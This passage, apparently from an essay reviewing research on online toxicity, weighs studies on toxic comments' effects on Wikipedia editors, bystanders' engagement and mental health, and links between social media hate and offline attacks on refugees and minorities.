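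Their estimates also don't separate insults from threats or identity attacks. The study identified toxic comments with Perspective, according to a news summary, *Toxic comments associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023). Smirnov and colleagues found larger losses of activity when they raised the score a comment needed to count as toxic, which they attribute to the remaining comments being more severe. But a classifier's score mainly measures its confidence that a comment is toxic. If a toxic comment reduces an editor's activity by 1.5 days and a fifth of the comments above a low threshold are harmless, the average loss will be only 1.2 days. Raising the threshold could increase the estimate just by removing harmless comments.

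The UK survey links fear of particular harms to particular kinds of withdrawal. People who feared trolling were less comfortable sharing opinions or challenging content they disagreed with. People who feared misogyny, cyberstalking or doxxing were less comfortable sharing photos. These are correlations, and a cautious person may both fear trolls and dislike posting. Stevens and colleagues also ran 84 tests, about four of which would look significant by chance alone. Still, only 23% of women were comfortable expressing political opinions online, compared with 40% of men, so people may withdraw before anyone has attacked them.

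### Effects on bystanders

The evidence on bystanders is stronger because researchers can hide toxic posts from randomly chosen people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. After two weeks of recording everyone's activity, the extension began to hide toxic text from about half of them on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It hid any text that the classifier Detoxify scored above 0.3 for toxicity. Over six weeks, it removed about 7% of the posts and comments these users would have seen.

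Hiding toxic content reduced time on Facebook by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and time on YouTube by 0.6 minutes, or 7%. Time on Twitter didn't clearly change. Users went through at least 23% less content on Facebook, even counting the hidden posts. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mostly other social media. With a more cautious calculation of uncertainty, the overall drop in engagement was only borderline significant, though the evidence for the drop on Facebook was stronger.

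The experiment measured the average user's time on a whole website, so it can still be true that toxic content is likely to make someone leave a discussion. If a comment makes its target leave 20 minutes early but keeps nine onlookers reading for three minutes longer each, total time on the site rises by seven minutes even though the target left.

More time online is also poor evidence that toxic content is harmless. Someone may hate seeing a cruel post but still feel compelled to read the replies or join the argument. Users who saw less toxic content because of the extension also posted less of it, and the average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Toxic content can therefore harm a discussion by making bystanders more hostile, even while it holds their attention.

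*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) offers weaker evidence on the same question. It describes an experiment in India that replaced some users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts. These users spent 35% less time online on average and shared 20% fewer toxic posts. However, random posts are also less likely to match a person's interests, which could explain the drop in time even if toxicity had no effect. Among users who had previously seen very little toxic content, those with random feeds saw more of it than those with personalised feeds.

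In a later experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and measured symptoms of anxiety and depression with standard questionnaires. Surprisingly, symptoms got worse by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen content had no clear effect, so the cause probably wasn't simply that people saw fewer posts.

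Loneliness may explain part of the result. It rose by 0.34 standard deviations among people who answered the loneliness question both before and after the six weeks, and by 0.21 in a pooled estimate with more participants. Symptoms also rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts from personal contacts, perhaps because hiding a friend's angry post also hides what the friend is doing and thinking.

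The experiment didn't measure how the targets of those posts felt, and it covered only desktop users. The main analysis included 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though dropout rates were similar in both groups. The filter used an overall toxicity score, which is often high for friendly swearing, so some of the loneliness may have come from losing posts that weren't hostile. For half of the treatment group, the extension also hid posts that Perspective scored highly for "alienation", language that treats opponents as inferior or less than human. Symptoms rose about equally in both halves. The experiment didn't test a filter that hid only threats and identity attacks, which might have had a different effect.

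### An identity attack compared with a profane insult

In 2024, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment comparing two kinds of toxic post directly. Each of about 4,050 Americans saw one of four posts. One declared hatred of Black people, and its harmless counterpart declared hatred of Mondays. Another called the reader a moron, using a strong swear word, and its milder counterpart called the reader "very misguided". Participants could click to read the comments, and they named the lowest payment they would accept to transcribe 100 similar posts. People should demand more to transcribe posts they find unpleasant.

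| Effect of the toxic version | Identity attack | Profane insult |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the comments | +9.4 percentage points | +2.8 points (not significant) |
| Payment demanded | +$0.62 | +$0.03 (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating, out of 100 | 35.2 to 23.9 | 33.8 to 38.9 |

The identity attack drew more clicks even though people found it less entertaining, which supports the argument that attention and enjoyment can move in opposite directions. The payments suggest it was also more unpleasant to read than the profane insult, but this evidence is weak. The two effects differ by $0.59, with a standard error of about $0.42, so chance could easily explain the gap. The $0.62 effect also stops being significant if the analysis leaves out the pilot study or includes only people who passed every comprehension check. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues no longer mention the payment result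 in their abstract, which they revised in May 2026.

The entertainment ratings differ much more clearly, but the experiment used only one post of each kind, so the results may depend on the particular wording. The experiment also doesn't separate profanity from insults, because the profane post was also insulting. When asked later, 40% of the people who had read that post recalled seeing hate speech. A better test would compare "You're wrong", "You're d*mn wrong", "You're a moron" and "You're a d*mn moron", and add versions with a threat or a slur.

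The experiments by Pradel and colleagues did include threats, but they measured which posts people wanted a platform to remove, not how reading the posts affected them. None of these experiments compares insults, slurs, threats and profanity by the distress they cause.

### Violence and loss offline

The strongest evidence on violence comes from studies of hate crimes. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz examined attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts on Facebook became more common, attacks rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use than in otherwise similar towns. The link weakened during internet and Facebook outages. Local politics and the news don't normally cause outages, so this makes it harder to argue that hostile towns simply had more Facebook users and more attacks.

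Müller and Schwarz found that after Donald Trump's first presidential campaign began, hate crimes against Muslims rose more in US counties with heavier Twitter use. To separate Twitter's effect from other local differences, they used its early spread in places with connections to a 2007 festival that promoted it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues used a similar method for the Russian network VK and found that social media increased ethnic hate crimes only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong.

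Moderation may reduce such violence. A German law passed in 2017 required large platforms to remove clearly illegal content quickly. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found that attacks on refugees fell more in places with more far-right Facebook users after the law passed. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite this study as a reason to keep moderating, despite their own findings on mental health.

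These studies compare towns, counties and periods, so they don't show that a particular attacker had read a particular post. A Facebook outage stops people from organising there as well as from reading hateful posts, and the studies of Twitter and VK measure the effect of a whole social network. None of the studies separates open calls for violence from polite hostility, so they don't show which is more dangerous. They concern hatred of groups, so they can't show whether personal insults, profanity or sexually explicit comments lead to violence.

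Online abuse can also cause losses offline without any violence. In the UK survey, 9% of people felt that something online had damaged their career, and 15% felt that it had damaged their relationships. As with distress, respondents weren't asked which harm was responsible. The woman who left home after the threat to shoot at her house lost several days of ordinary life, even though nobody came to the house.
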